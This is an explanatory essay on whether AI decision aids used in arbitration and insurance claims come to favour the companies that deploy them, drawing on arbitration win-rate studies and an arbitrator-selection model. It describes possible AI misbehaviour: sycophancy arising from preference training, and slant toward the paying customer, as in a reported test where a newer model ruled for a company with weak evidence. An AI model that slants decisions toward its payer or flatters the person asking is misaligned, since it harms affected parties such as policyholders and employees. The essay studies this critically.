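# Whether AI decision aids drift toward the interests of the customers who deploy them

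## What drift toward the customer would mean

A decision aid is software that drafts, scores or recommends a decision on a dispute or claim, whether or not a person signs off on it. The vendor builds or sells the aid, and the deployer buys it, configures it and applies it to cases. The affected party is the person or firm whose case is at issue and who had no part in choosing the software, such as a patient whose insurer has refused to pay for an operation or an employee in a wage dispute. Drift toward the customer would mean that the aid comes to favour the deployer more and more because the deployer pays for it.

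The incentive to build these systems is clear in arbitration, a private procedure in which a hired decision-maker replaces a court. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that companies and arbitration providers have strong financial reasons to automate simple cases, since software doesn't need a hearing room or days to deliberate. Many consumer and employment contracts in the United States already send disputes to arbitration, and critics object that the arbitrator's fee is typically paid by the company, which returns with case after case. Software could have the same problem. No published study seems to have followed a working decision aid for years to find out, so most of the evidence comes from related areas, such as arbitration records and laboratory tests of language models.

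### A rising win rate

In an invented case, an insurer uses an aid to decide disputed claims. The aid rules for the insurer in 70% of them in the first year and 76% two years later. The rise could mean that the aid has come to favour its customer, as a lawyer for the policyholders would suspect, but it could also have at least three innocent explanations.

The insurer may win more often because the claims reaching the aid have become weaker, even if policyholders ask for the same things as before. Suppose the aid decides 100 disputed claims, 30 of them good, and gets every one right. The insurer wins 70%. Now suppose the insurer's staff get better at recognizing claims they would lose, and pay eight of the good ones before they reach the aid. Only 22 of the remaining 92 claims are good, so the insurer wins 76%, even though the aid has not changed and eight people were paid sooner.

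Legal scholars have studied this effect since the 1980s. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that the disputes that reach a decision are not a random sample of all disputes. In one study it describes, experts reread the files of medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not, because the parties tended to settle the valid claims.

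The insurer may argue better than it used to, because it sees thousands of files and learns which documents matter, while a policyholder may write only one appeal in a lifetime. An aid that weighs documentation properly will then find for the insurer more often, as a careful human judge would. The insurer may also have changed its policies, lawfully and with notice. If the new wording excludes damage from slow leaks, an aid that applies it will refuse claims it would have allowed two years before.

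The remaining explanation is the lawyer's: the aid favours the insurer because the insurer is the customer.

### Slant and drift

Slant is the name for that last effect. For any party to a dispute,

slant = P(party wins | file, party pays) − P(party wins | same file, party does not pay)

where P is a probability and the upright bar means "given". The file is everything the aid has to go on in the case: the claim, the evidence, both sides' arguments and the terms of the policy. A probability makes sense even for a single file, because a language model can give different answers when someone runs it twice on the same text. If the insurer wins a water-damage file in 60 runs out of 100 when it is the customer, and in 52 out of 100 when a policyholders' association is, the slant on that file is 8 percentage points.

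Drift is growth over time in an aid's slant toward the customer, whether or not anyone intends it. An aid whose slant rises from 2 points one year to 8 in a later year has drifted, while one that stays at 8 has a standing bias but no drift.

The win rate is not enough to settle either question. Let *q* be the insurer's chance of winning a file when it is not the customer, and let *s* be the slant. The insurer's win rate is then the average of *q* + *s* over all the files that year. It can rise because the files are different (with weaker claims, better argument or new policy terms), because *q* has gone up on the same files, or because *s* has gone up. Only a rise in *s* is drift. It is just as easy to miss drift, because if the insurer starts contesting stronger claims while *s* grows, the two changes can cancel and the win rate will stay at 70%.

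Win rates can still be informative. Klerman and Lee find that, under many plausible assumptions, comparing the share of cases each side wins across years or decision-makers does reveal something about the decision-makers. This largely contradicts some scholars' earlier view that win rates support no such inference. A move from 70% to 76% is a good reason to start investigating.

A real example of a rise in *q* is larger than the invented one. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test on 99 disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers. The testers gave the same files and instructions to two successive versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The company won 86% of the cases under the older version and 95% under the newer. Eleven outcomes changed, ten in the company's favour. In one, a customer disputed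 a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one accepted that the company's defence was weak but still ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

The people who ran this test also run Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with panels of human jurors, so they stand to gain from showing that a single model is unreliable. The counts are simple, though, which makes this less of a concern. They cannot show a slant toward the paying company, because nobody varied who was paying. The model changed its view of who has to prove what, which would presumably have helped any company in Lemon's position. The effect on Lemon's customers is the same whether or not the model was favoring Lemon.

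The definition also has a gap, because an aid can have a slant of zero even though commercial pressure has biased it. A vendor that sells only to insurers and keeps whichever version of its model they like best may end up with an aid that favours every insurer, whether or not that insurer is a customer. If the same file is run again with a policyholder as the customer, the result stays the same, so the slant is zero. Detecting this bias requires an outside comparison, such as an earlier version of the aid or a human decision on the same file. In the Kleros test, the older Claude found for the consumer in 14 cases and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 in only three, and the human jurors' decisions were closer to Claude's.

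### Repeat players and one-time parties

The idea that repeat parties have an advantage is much older than AI decision aids. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divided the users of courts into those who appear only occasionally, such as accident victims, and those who fight many similar cases over time, such as insurance companies. A repeat player in the full sense expects more cases of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them and has the resources to pursue its long-run interest. A one-time party has a single dispute, which may be worth a large part of what the person owns or so little that it is hardly worth pursuing.

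Galanter lists nine advantages of the repeat player. It writes the contract and keeps the records, so it knows what is coming and can prepare. It has specialists at hand and spreads their cost over many cases. It gets to know the officials. It has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. It can risk a total loss in some cases for a better result over hundreds, while someone with everything staked on one case must avoid the worst outcome.

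The other four concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby for rules that suit it. It can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. It can tell which rules will matter in practice, and it can spend what it takes to make them matter. According to a study of car makers and their dealers that Galanter quotes, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers' time in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidance for the future.

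Nearly all of these advantages improve the repeat player's case, or the law that applies to it, without affecting the judge's neutrality. An insurer that wins because it has better records would also win before a neutral judge, so the slant would be zero. Familiarity with the officials is the exception, because it can produce something close to slant without anyone intending it. Galanter quotes an observer of a small claims court where the clerk, after months of scheduling cases for the same few creditors, seemed more inclined to believe the creditor than the debtor, because "one was told by a man he knew and the other by a stranger".

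Buying and configuring the software that makes the decisions would go further than anything on Galanter's list. Galanter comes closest in a footnote that quotes another scholar's remark that a litigant with many cases can pick the most favourable forum.

Galanter cautions against equating repeat players with the rich. A homeless alcoholic whom the police arrest every month is a repeat player with hardly any of the advantages, and a wealthy person on trial for the first time is a one-time party. *Afterword* (1975) gives court figures in which businesses and government bodies won outright 65% of their cases against individuals, while individuals won outright only 20% of theirs against such organizations. Galanter concluded that this pattern fitted the theory, but that there was no direct evidence that the advantages had caused it.

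### Who owes neutrality to whom

Whether slant is a fault depends on what the deployer has promised, or what the law demands of it.

Any slant is a fault in a forum that serves both sides, and arbitration is the main example. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) already offer an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes if the parties opt in, with a human arbitrator who reviews and issues the award. Horton, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, explains that American courts can set an award aside only if the arbitrators exceeded their powers, misbehaved or showed bias, and generally cannot examine the reasoning. A slant of a few points, spread over thousands of awards that each look reasonable, would be very hard to prove on those grounds.

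An insurer that decides claims against itself isn't expected to be as impartial as a court, but it can't decide them however it likes. The US Supreme Court held in *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008), as summarised by SCOTUSblog, that an administrator of an employee benefit plan who both evaluates and pays claims has a conflict of interest, and that the weight of this conflict depends on the circumstances. The rule is stricter for disability benefits under such plans. Under *Claims procedure*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, a plan must not hire, pay, promote or dismiss anyone, such as a claims adjudicator or medical expert, according to how likely that person is to support denials.

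That rule describes the worry about decision aids almost exactly, except that its wording covers persons and individuals. It bars an insurer from favouring an employee for supporting denials, but it is unclear from the text whether it also bars the insurer from renewing a software licence for the same reason. The formula for slant is also hard to apply in practice. Its second half requires a different customer, but in a claims department the customer is always the insurer, so someone has to create the comparison by running the same file again with a different paying party.

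An adviser who works openly for one side owes the other side no neutrality. A lawyer's drafting software, for example, should make the best case for the lawyer's client. But when the client asks how the case is likely to end, a flattering forecast can harm the client, who may go to trial and lose when they could have settled. The same software can also work for one side in one setting and serve as a neutral decision-maker in another. The American Arbitration Association (2026) now sells a simulator that lets one party alone see how its dispute might come out, using the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. If the association tuned that reasoning to please the simulator's users, the arbitrator could change too.

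### Where a customer can shape a language model

Many newer decision aids are built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document, including an insurance decision, but it has no consistent way of answering questions and isn't set up to serve any particular client.

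Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often the deployer's own. AAA-ICDR, for instance, trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. A fine-tuned model picks up the patterns in its examples, good and bad. If an insurer supplies its old decisions, and its staff used to resolve doubts in the insurer's favour, the model will tend to do so too.

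In preference training, people or an automated grader compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The result depends on whose preferences are used, since claims managers and policyholders might well prefer different drafts of the same decision.

The simplest of these tools is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the deployer gives the model before any case is entered. It sets out the model's role, the policy terms it should apply and the form of its answer. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction to treat undocumented losses as unproven, can change the outcome of many cases the same day. But an auditor who obtains the prompt can read it, delete the sentence and run the cases again. Fine-tuning and preference training change the millions or billions of numbers that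 make up the model, and nobody can identify the effects simply by reading those numbers.

A well-known side effect of preference training is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or favours the person it is answering, against the evidence. It can arise because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the model is trained on their approval. If a claims handler at the insurer asks the question, sycophancy would slant the answer toward the insurer without anyone instructing the model to do so. But the person asking is not always acting for the customer. If a policyholder argues a claim directly with the insurer's chatbot, sycophancy would favour the policyholder against the insurer, which is the customer.

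## What arbitration records show about companies that return

Companies paid arbitrators to decide disputes long before they could buy software to do it, and since the 1990s researchers have counted who wins. Most of these counts use files from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider of employment arbitration in the United States. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that the employer paid the entire fee, apart from a small filing charge, in 97% of the AAA employment cases it covered.

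An arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the employer, especially one with many more cases to come. Companies that return win more often than companies that appear once. That is consistent with arbitrators favouring them, but it is much harder to tell whether they do.

### The early counts

In an early study, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes*, Bingham (1995) reported that employees recovered a larger share of the money they claimed than employers did. This tended to contradict the theory that arbitrators side with whoever can pay them more.

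Two years later, the same scholar, who now publishes as Lisa Blomgren Amsler, compared employers that returned to arbitration with those that did not. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997) used 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one of them. Repeat employers won significantly more often. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015), which reviews this research, reports win rates of 16% for employees facing a repeat employer and 71% for those facing a one-time employer. Employees who beat a repeat employer recovered 11% of their claim, compared with 48% against a one-time employer.

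A gap of 55 percentage points is so large that the cases themselves were probably different. *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016) describes a follow-up study by Bingham of 203 cases that supports this. Employees won only 13 of the 61 claims that arose from a personnel manual, but 75 of the 109 that arose from an individually negotiated contract. Many of the claims against repeat employers arose from manuals. An employer writes its own manual and can reserve wide rights to dismiss people, so these employees had weaker legal claims regardless of who arbitrated. Employees also won only 5 of the 20 cases in which the employer had used the same arbitrator before, compared with 86 of 155 otherwise, but most of those 20 claims came from manuals too.

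Colvin had much better data, because California had begun to require arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their cases. The sample covers 3,945 employment cases that the AAA handled nationwide between 2003 and 2007. All of them fell under arbitration clauses that the employer had written, so individually negotiated contracts no longer distort the comparison. An arbitrator issued an award in 1,213 of the cases. Employees won 21.4% of these, counting any award of money as a win. They won 31.6% against employers that appeared once in the data and 16.9% against employers that appeared more often.

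Colvin also looked at repeat pairs, meaning an employer and an arbitrator who met in more than one case. In cases against repeat employers, employees won 18.6% of those without a repeat pair and 12.0% of those with one. Employees who faced a repeat pair and had no lawyer won 8.0% of their cases.

Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise had objected to counting the first case in a pair, because an arbitrator can hardly reward an employer for business it hasn't brought yet. Colvin replied that an arbitrator who hopes to be chosen again has a reason to make a good impression the first time. The choice made little difference. Employees won 12.0% of repeat-pair cases and 23.4% of all others when the first case was counted, and 11.4% and 22.6% when it wasn't.

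### Odds and probabilities

To separate these influences, Colvin fitted a logit model, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a win while the others stay fixed. The factors were whether the employer was a repeat employer, whether the employer and the arbitrator were a repeat pair, whether the employee lacked a lawyer, and the year of the decision. An employee's odds of winning were 48.6% lower against a repeat employer, and a further 40.2% lower if the employer and the arbitrator were a repeat pair.

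Colvin describes this as a fall in the "chance" of winning, but odds and probabilities are different things. The odds of an event are the probability *p* that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Employees win 31.6% of the time against one-time employers, which is odds of 0.316 / 0.684, or 0.462. Cutting those odds by 48.6% leaves 0.237. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves converts them back to a probability, 0.237 / 1.237, or 19.2%. The employee's probability of winning has fallen by about two-fifths, less than the fall in the odds. Cutting the odds by a further 40.2% for a repeat pair leaves 0.142, a probability of 12.4%.

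These results are close to the raw win rates of 18.6% and 12.0%. This is unsurprising because the model included little other information, and none about the strength of the claim or the size of the employer.

Colvin and Gough (2015) later examined 2,802 awards from an 11-year period. Again, larger employers with more cases won more often, and arbitrators awarded less against them. Employers also did better when they used the same arbitrator more than once.

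### The heaviest users

Amsler and Colvin both put a company with two cases in the same group as a company with hundreds. Horton and Chandrasekher suspected that this grouping hid something. Their consumer study covers 1,407 AAA awards in cases that consumers filed between July 2009 and December 2013. Consumers won 35% of these cases. When Horton and Chandrasekher ran Colvin's model on the awards, repeat companies had no statistically significant advantage. Companies in repeat pairs did. The consumer's odds of winning were 41% lower in those cases, almost the same effect that Colvin found.

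They then sorted the companies into five groups by how often each appeared in the AAA's records: once, 2 to 11 times, 12 to 127, 128 to 276, and more than 276. They also sorted pairs by how often they had met, and accounted for the size of the claim, the length of the case, the type of hearing and the experience of the consumer's lawyer. In this analysis, the repeat-pair effect disappeared. Companies with 2 to 127 cases did no better than one-time companies, but a consumer's odds of winning were 79% lower against companies with 128 to 276 cases and 94% lower against those with more than 276.

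The 94% depends on very few consumer victories. When Horton and Chandrasekher analysed damages, they had only three wins against companies in the top group, too few for a reliable estimate. The claims may also have been unusually weak. Some of the companies that used arbitration most had promised $7,500 to any customer who recovered more in arbitration than the company had offered in settlement, which gave customers a reason to pursue doubtful claims to the end.

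That promise can't explain the whole pattern, because something similar appears in employment cases, where Horton and Chandrasekher knew of no heavy user that paid such a bonus. They studied 1,082 employment awards from the same years, and employees won 18% of them. The employee's odds of winning were about 58% lower against companies in the top two groups than against one-time employers. Companies with fewer cases had no significant advantage.

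The employment study also suggests how researchers could mistake an advantage of heavy users for a repeat-pair effect if their model doesn't separate heavy users from light ones. A company with hundreds of cases will meet some arbitrators again simply because it has so many. In the sample Horton and Chandrasekher used for their model, 57% of the employees who faced a repeat pair were up against a company from the top two groups, compared with 20% of other employees. When the model included only yes-or-no markers for repeat pairs, the employer's repeat-pair effect came close to statistical significance. It vanished once they added the groups and other controls, and they concluded that they had found no evidence of bias among arbitrators.

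This conclusion may be too strong. If arbitrators court the employers with the most business to give, they have a reason to favour the heaviest users, even those they haven't worked for before. Heavy users would then win more often with every arbitrator, and having had the same arbitrator before would give them no further advantage. Colvin also counted only earlier meetings in employment cases when identifying repeat pairs, while Horton and Chandrasekher included consumer cases, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

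*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) examines 40,775 cases that people filed with four arbitration providers, rather than the AAA alone, between 2010 and 2016. It finds that companies that return have an advantage, but that law firms that return on behalf of consumers, employees and patients also do well. In several settings, having a lawyer with arbitration experience affected the win rate more than any other factor.

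In the earlier employment study, employees without a lawyer won 7% of their cases, those whose lawyer appeared once in the data won 19%, and those with a returning lawyer won 28%. Returning lawyers may win more often because they argue better or turn down weak cases. But they also have future cases to bring, so an arbitrator who wants more work might want to please both sides.

In the consumer study, by contrast, people with the most experienced lawyers did worse than people with none. Horton and Chandrasekher traced this reversal to a single law firm whose business strategy was apparently to file waves of claims without merit.

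### Experience or identity

Colvin lists several reasons why a returning employer might win more often even when the arbitrator is neutral. It may have the resources and experience that Galanter described, treat its staff more fairly, or have an internal complaints procedure that resolves the good claims early.

Two further possibilities concern the arbitrator. Arbitrators may favour an employer in the hope of more work, which is a familiar suspicion. Or a returning employer may learn which arbitrators tend to side with employers and pick them, while an employee with a single case cannot know whom to avoid. In the second case, the slant would be zero because no arbitrator would be changing a ruling for the fee, but employees would still lose more often. A company that tries several decision aids and buys the one with the most convenient results would be doing much the same as an employer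 who picks favourable arbitrators.

In a separate study of 4,570 AAA consumer awards, Chandrasekher and Horton tested whether companies benefit from experience or from their own characteristics. If experience matters, a company should do better in its later cases than in its first, whereas its own characteristics should help it from the start. According to the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*, the results fit the second explanation better.

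This makes practice in arbitration a less likely explanation, but arbitrators may still favor some companies. A company's characteristics include its lawyers, its contracts, the kinds of claims its customers bring, and its value as a source of work. An arbitrator can see that a national bank is a desirable customer the first time the bank appears. To find out whether this influences arbitrators, researchers have to look at how arbitrators are chosen, as Egan, Matvos and Seru did for disputes between investors and their brokers.

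### Settlement and the courts

Only about three in ten cases in the AAA samples ended in an award, so the choice of which cases to settle could have a large effect on the win rate. In 1984, Priest and Klein argued that when both sides can judge a case well, they settle the clear cases and fight only the close ones. Each side should then win about half of the remaining cases, whether the rules favour plaintiffs or defendants. But employees in arbitration win around a fifth. Horton and Chandrasekher explain that this may be because companies predict results better than employees do, and so fight fewer of the strong claims.

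The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a research centre at Northwestern University, thought this was the likely explanation for companies' advantage in consumer cases. Its 2009 study, as Horton and Chandrasekher summarise it, found that consumers won 43% of their cases against companies that had already given the AAA their contact details for new claims, and 56% against other companies. The first group of companies also resolved 71% of their cases before an award, compared with 55% for the others.

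In the later employment data the difference is reversed. The heaviest users resolved 68% of their cases before an award, and one-time employers resolved 74%. Horton and Chandrasekher treat this as evidence against the settlement explanation, but it is only partial evidence, because which cases a company settles matters more than how many. A company that settles the strongest 68 of 100 claims will face weaker claims at its hearings than one that settles 74 at random. Neither percentage includes claims that an employer resolves through its own complaints procedure, because those never reach the AAA. Elizabeth Hill, who studied 200 AAA employment cases, called this the "appellate effect" because the arbitrator acts like an appeal court, seeing only complaints that the employer has already rejected.

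Repeat players may also do just as well in court, as Galanter's theory predicts. If so, there is less reason to attribute their success in arbitration to the fact that one side pays the arbitrator. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), an undergraduate thesis on AAA employment cases from 2012 to 2018, found that the largest and most experienced companies had a significant advantage, but found no evidence that it was unique to arbitration.

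Colvin reports that employees won 21.4% of cases in arbitration, against 36.4% in federal discrimination trials. These rates are hard to compare directly because, as the law professor Stephen Ware warned in a passage Colvin quotes, nobody knows whether the two systems receive similar cases. Colvin shares this concern but thinks the gap is worth measuring anyway, much as economists measured the gap between men's and women's wages before trying to explain it.

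### What the records leave out

Employment records offer almost no way to measure slant directly, because the employer nearly always pays the arbitrator. Researchers can't approximate a direct measurement by matching similar cases either, because the AAA data that Colvin used omit the legal basis of the claim and the arbitrator's full decision. They can only look for patterns that slant would probably produce, such as a repeat-pair effect, and studies disagree about that effect.

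The records allow a rough check for drift. If arbitrators had increasingly favored returning employers, the difference in results between returning and one-time employers should have grown over the years. Employees did about 15 percentage points worse against returning employers in the awards Colvin studied, from cases filed between 2003 and 2007, and about 6 points worse in those Horton and Chandrasekher studied, from cases filed between 2009 and 2013. This is weak evidence, because the studies define a returning employer differently and both figures mix any bias with all the other advantages of large companies, but it does not support the idea that the bias was growing.

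### The National Arbitration Forum

Colvin warns that the AAA may be a best case, because it has agreed to fairness rules and checks that companies follow them. The National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of consumer debt cases, had a much worse reputation by the end of the 2000s. Minnesota's attorney general sued it in July 2009, alleging that it presented itself as independent while hiding its ties to the debt-collection industry, and that an investment group had stakes in both the Forum and a major collection business. Within days, before any court had tested the allegations, the Forum agreed to a consent judgment (a court-approved settlement) and stopped accepting new consumer cases.

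Four years earlier, Ernst & Young had studied the Forum's cases with funding from the American Bankers Association. It found that consumers had won 53 of 97 awards against lenders, or 55%, and cited this as evidence that arbitration did not harm them, Horton and Chandrasekher report. But the study covered only claims that consumers had brought, while the lawsuit was mainly about cases that companies had brought to collect debts.

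The organization that ran the arbitrations was also alleged to have a conflict of interest. Comparing repeat lenders with one-time lenders might not have revealed it, because an organization with a stake in debt collection would have had a reason to favour both.

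## How the wish to be chosen again shapes decisions

Disputes between American investors and their brokers go to arbitrators who earn a fee only if the parties choose them. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied how this affects awards. They found that brokerage firms are better than customers at picking arbitrators who suit them, and they built a mathematical model to estimate how much arbitrators as a group have lowered their awards to get picked.

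The data cover 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019. The median claim was $240,000, and the average award was 53% of the sum claimed. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, runs all the arbitrations, and nearly every brokerage contract requires them. This avoids a problem with the AAA records, where a company can choose whether to use arbitration and which provider to use.

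Chance also plays a useful part in how the parties choose an arbitrator. For most of the period, a computer drew ten names at random from the arbitrators available in the area and sent the list to both sides. Each side struck names it didn't want and ranked the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking got the case. (Larger claims usually have three arbitrators, each from a separate list.) If the firm and the customer know the arbitrators equally well, each will strike those who favour the other and someone in between will get the case, so an arbitrator would gain nothing by leaning toward the industry.

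### Measuring how arbitrators lean

An arbitrator who awards little may simply have had weak cases. To allow for this, Egan, Matvos and Seru fitted a statistical model of the form

award ÷ sum claimed = case + place + year + arbitrator + chance

The case term covers the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim, and the adviser's experience and record of misconduct. The arbitrator term is how much more or less an arbitrator tends to award than others do in similar cases at the same place and time.

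Adding a term for each arbitrator raised the share of variation in awards that the model explained from 19% to 55%. That increase overstates how much the choice of arbitrator matters, because many arbitrators had only a few cases, and a model with thousands of extra terms will fit the data better even if all arbitrators are alike. Egan and colleagues measured this effect with a placebo test, in which they assigned arbitrators to cases at random and fitted the model again. It still explained 37%, so about half of the increase was an artefact and the other half reflects real differences between arbitrators.

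After adjusting for this kind of noise, they found that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim. If the arbitrators' leanings follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that friendly.

The low awarders could still have had cases that were weak in ways the records don't show. To test this, the researchers added the 500 most common words in the case documents to the model. The model then explained about 85% of the variation in awards, but the estimates for individual arbitrators hardly changed. The researchers also corrected for selection using each arbitrator's distance from the hearing, because arbitrators who live far away are less likely to take the case, for reasons unrelated to its merits. This correction also made little difference.

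### Who gets picked

For 536 cases, Egan and his co-authors had the complete lists of names that the computer had drawn, so they could compare arbitrators who were candidates for the same case. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average awards.

That figure covers only arbitrators who had made at least five awards and had served as chairs, because the data on them are more reliable. Among all the arbitrators on the lists, the effect was less than half as strong and only borderline significant. Among those with at least seven awards, it was about three times as strong, but that sample is much smaller. Over a whole career, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry got about 8.5% more cases. The effect has the same direction in every version of the analysis, but its size is uncertain.

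A 2007 rule change provides another test. Each side could previously strike as many arbitrators as it liked, but FINRA has since limited the number (to four at first). If firms benefit from knowing whom to strike, fewer strikes should reduce their advantage. After the change, the link between leaning toward the industry and getting work weakened by roughly half, and awards rose by about 5 points. If both sides had been equally good at striking, the limit should have produced a wider mix of arbitrators without raising awards.

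Nearly all the customers had a lawyer, but an ordinary lawyer made no measurable difference to which arbitrator they got. Customers whose lawyers belonged to a bar association that specialises in investors' claims got arbitrators who typically award about 8 points more. Firms with a lot of arbitration experience did not get significantly friendlier arbitrators than other firms. Egan and colleagues see modest evidence of such an effect, but it almost disappears once they account for the size of the case and other details. This fits Chandrasekher and Horton's finding that companies in AAA arbitration gain little from practice. Less experienced brokerage firms seem to know most of what experienced ones know about arbitrators.

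### The model

This shows only that firms pick well from the arbitrators available. But arbitrators can presumably see who gets work, and they can change how they decide.

In the model, each arbitrator has a belief *b* about what share of the claim would be fair, and chooses a share *a* to award in practice. Egan and colleagues call *a* the arbitrator's slant. Slant in the sense used so far is closer to the gap between *b* and *a*, since that is the part of the decision that depends on wanting the work. An arbitrator whose name is on a list can expect to gain

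Γ(*a*) × (fee − θ × |*a* − *b*|)

where Γ(*a*) is the chance of getting the case and θ measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. The fee is $1,200, for a typical case of four days. The researchers set θ at $10,000, which means that an arbitrator would lower an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100.

Suppose an arbitrator thinks 60% would be fair and has a 5% chance of getting the case by awarding that much. If getting the case on those terms is worth $1,200 to the arbitrator, the expected gain is 5% of $1,200, or $60. Awarding 55% would raise the chance to 10% but take away $500 worth of peace of mind, so the expected gain would be slightly higher, at 10% of $700, or $70.

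An arbitrator's chance of getting a case depends on what the firm and the customer know about the arbitrators. In the model, firms know every arbitrator's *a* and customers know none. If the list has ten names and each side can strike four, the firm strikes the four most generous arbitrators and the customer strikes four at random. The four most generous then have no chance of getting the case, and each of the other six has a one-in-six chance.

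Every arbitrator therefore has a reason to be a little less generous than the others on the list. When some of them lower their awards, the rest become more likely to lose work, so they have a reason to do the same. If arbitrators cared only about money, so that θ was zero, they would all end up awarding as little as possible. But they also care about fairness, and with these values none of them would go more than 12 points below what they think is fair, because the discomfort would then outweigh the fee.

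In the model, arbitrators settle on *a* before they take any cases, so the model doesn't describe people who gradually give in to pressure. In the data, arbitrators' awards also did not change significantly from their first case to their fifth and beyond. If the wish for more work has affected these arbitrators, it seems to have produced a constant bias rather than drift.

### What it costs customers

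Egan and colleagues then used the awards to infer what arbitrators believed was fair. They estimate that if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random and neither side had a say, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the sum claimed, or by about $60,000 per case. Roughly 60% of that difference arises because firms pick the less generous arbitrators from the existing pool, and the other 40% because arbitrators across the pool award less than they believe is fair, by 3.5 percentage points on average.

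The evidence for the 3.5 points is weaker, because nobody can observe what arbitrators believe. The estimate depends on θ, which the researchers chose so that the model would reproduce the 5-point rise in awards after the 2007 rule. The financial crisis began at about the same time and may also have affected awards. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they made the fee matter half as much and one and a half times as much. But assuming a simpler distribution of beliefs in the model raises the total cost from 8 points to 13, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

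They also used the model to predict what would happen under other rules:

| Change | Effect on the average award, in points of the sum claimed |
|---|---|
| Double arbitrators' pay | −6 |
| Cut arbitrators' pay by a quarter | about +1 |
| Allow six strikes each instead of four | −6 |
| List fifteen names instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Remove arbitrators' interest in future work, but keep the strikes | about +1 |

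FINRA had considered raising arbitrators' pay to get fairer decisions. According to the model, doubling pay would cost the average customer $45,000, because each case would be worth more to the arbitrator, who would then have more reason to please the firm. Letting each side strike more arbitrators from the list would also hurt customers, because they don't know how to use their strikes.

Surprisingly, the last row shows that customers would gain only about a point if arbitrators stopped caring about future work and all awarded what they thought was fair. This is presumably because arbitrators who follow their own beliefs differ more from one another, so firms gain more by striking the generous ones. Making decision-makers honest therefore does little for customers as long as firms can still choose among them.

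A customer who learns as much about arbitrators as the firms do can strike the worst names, but still has to choose from a pool that has adapted to other customers' ignorance. The pool would shift back only if customers in general were well informed. Some people who expect a low award will not bring a claim. The weaker claims are dropped first, so those that remain are more likely to succeed, which makes the problem harder to see in win rates.

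### A slant that everyone shares

The researchers needed a model because comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a slant they all share. Suppose three arbitrators award 45%, 50% and 55% in similar cases. The third is 10 points more generous than the first, and that difference would be the same whether or not all three had cut their awards by 5 points to please the firms.

In the extreme case where arbitrators care only about money, they all give the same minimal award. Someone who compared their awards would find perfect agreement and might take it as a sign of fairness.

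If five vendors' decision aids give nearly the same results on a set of insurance claims, they may all be accurate, or they may all have adapted to the same insurers. To tell which, an auditor needs a standard from outside the market, such as the decisions of people no insurer chose or paid.

### When both sides know the decision-maker

Economists had long held a more favourable view of competition between arbitrators. Ashenfelter, in *Arbitrator Behavior*, argued that the usual way of choosing arbitrators should make their decisions "statistically exchangeable", meaning that knowing who the arbitrator is doesn't help predict the result. If both sides can reject an arbitrator who leans toward the other, anyone who wants to keep working has to stay near the middle. Marburger (2018), in *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball*, describes the same idea for disputes over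 baseball players' pay, where arbitrators who want more work have a reason to decide cases much as their colleagues do.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from disputes in which both sides are well informed. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) studied pay disputes between police unions and towns in New Jersey. Both sides commented on a list of seven arbitrators and shared the fee. In some cases the arbitrator had to accept one side's final offer unchanged, and the unions won a large share of these because they had made more cautious offers. Their success looked like a bias toward unions, but the arbitrators were applying the same standards as in cases where they could set the pay rise themselves.

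When both sides are informed, the model of the brokerage disputes is consistent with Ashenfelter's conclusion. Each side can strike four of the ten names, so the firm removes the four most generous arbitrators, the customer removes the four least generous, and one of the two in the middle gets the case. Arbitrators therefore gain by moving toward the middle. The average award would be about 60%, close to what arbitrators believe is fair, and awards would vary much less from case to case. The wish to be chosen again is harmful only when one side does the choosing or knows much more than the other.

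Marburger (1994), in *Is Exchangeable Arbitrator Behavior Necessarily Deliberate?*, points out that theory predicts similar awards even when arbitrators aren't trying to avoid rejection. Agreement between arbitrators therefore doesn't show that they are trying to avoid it.

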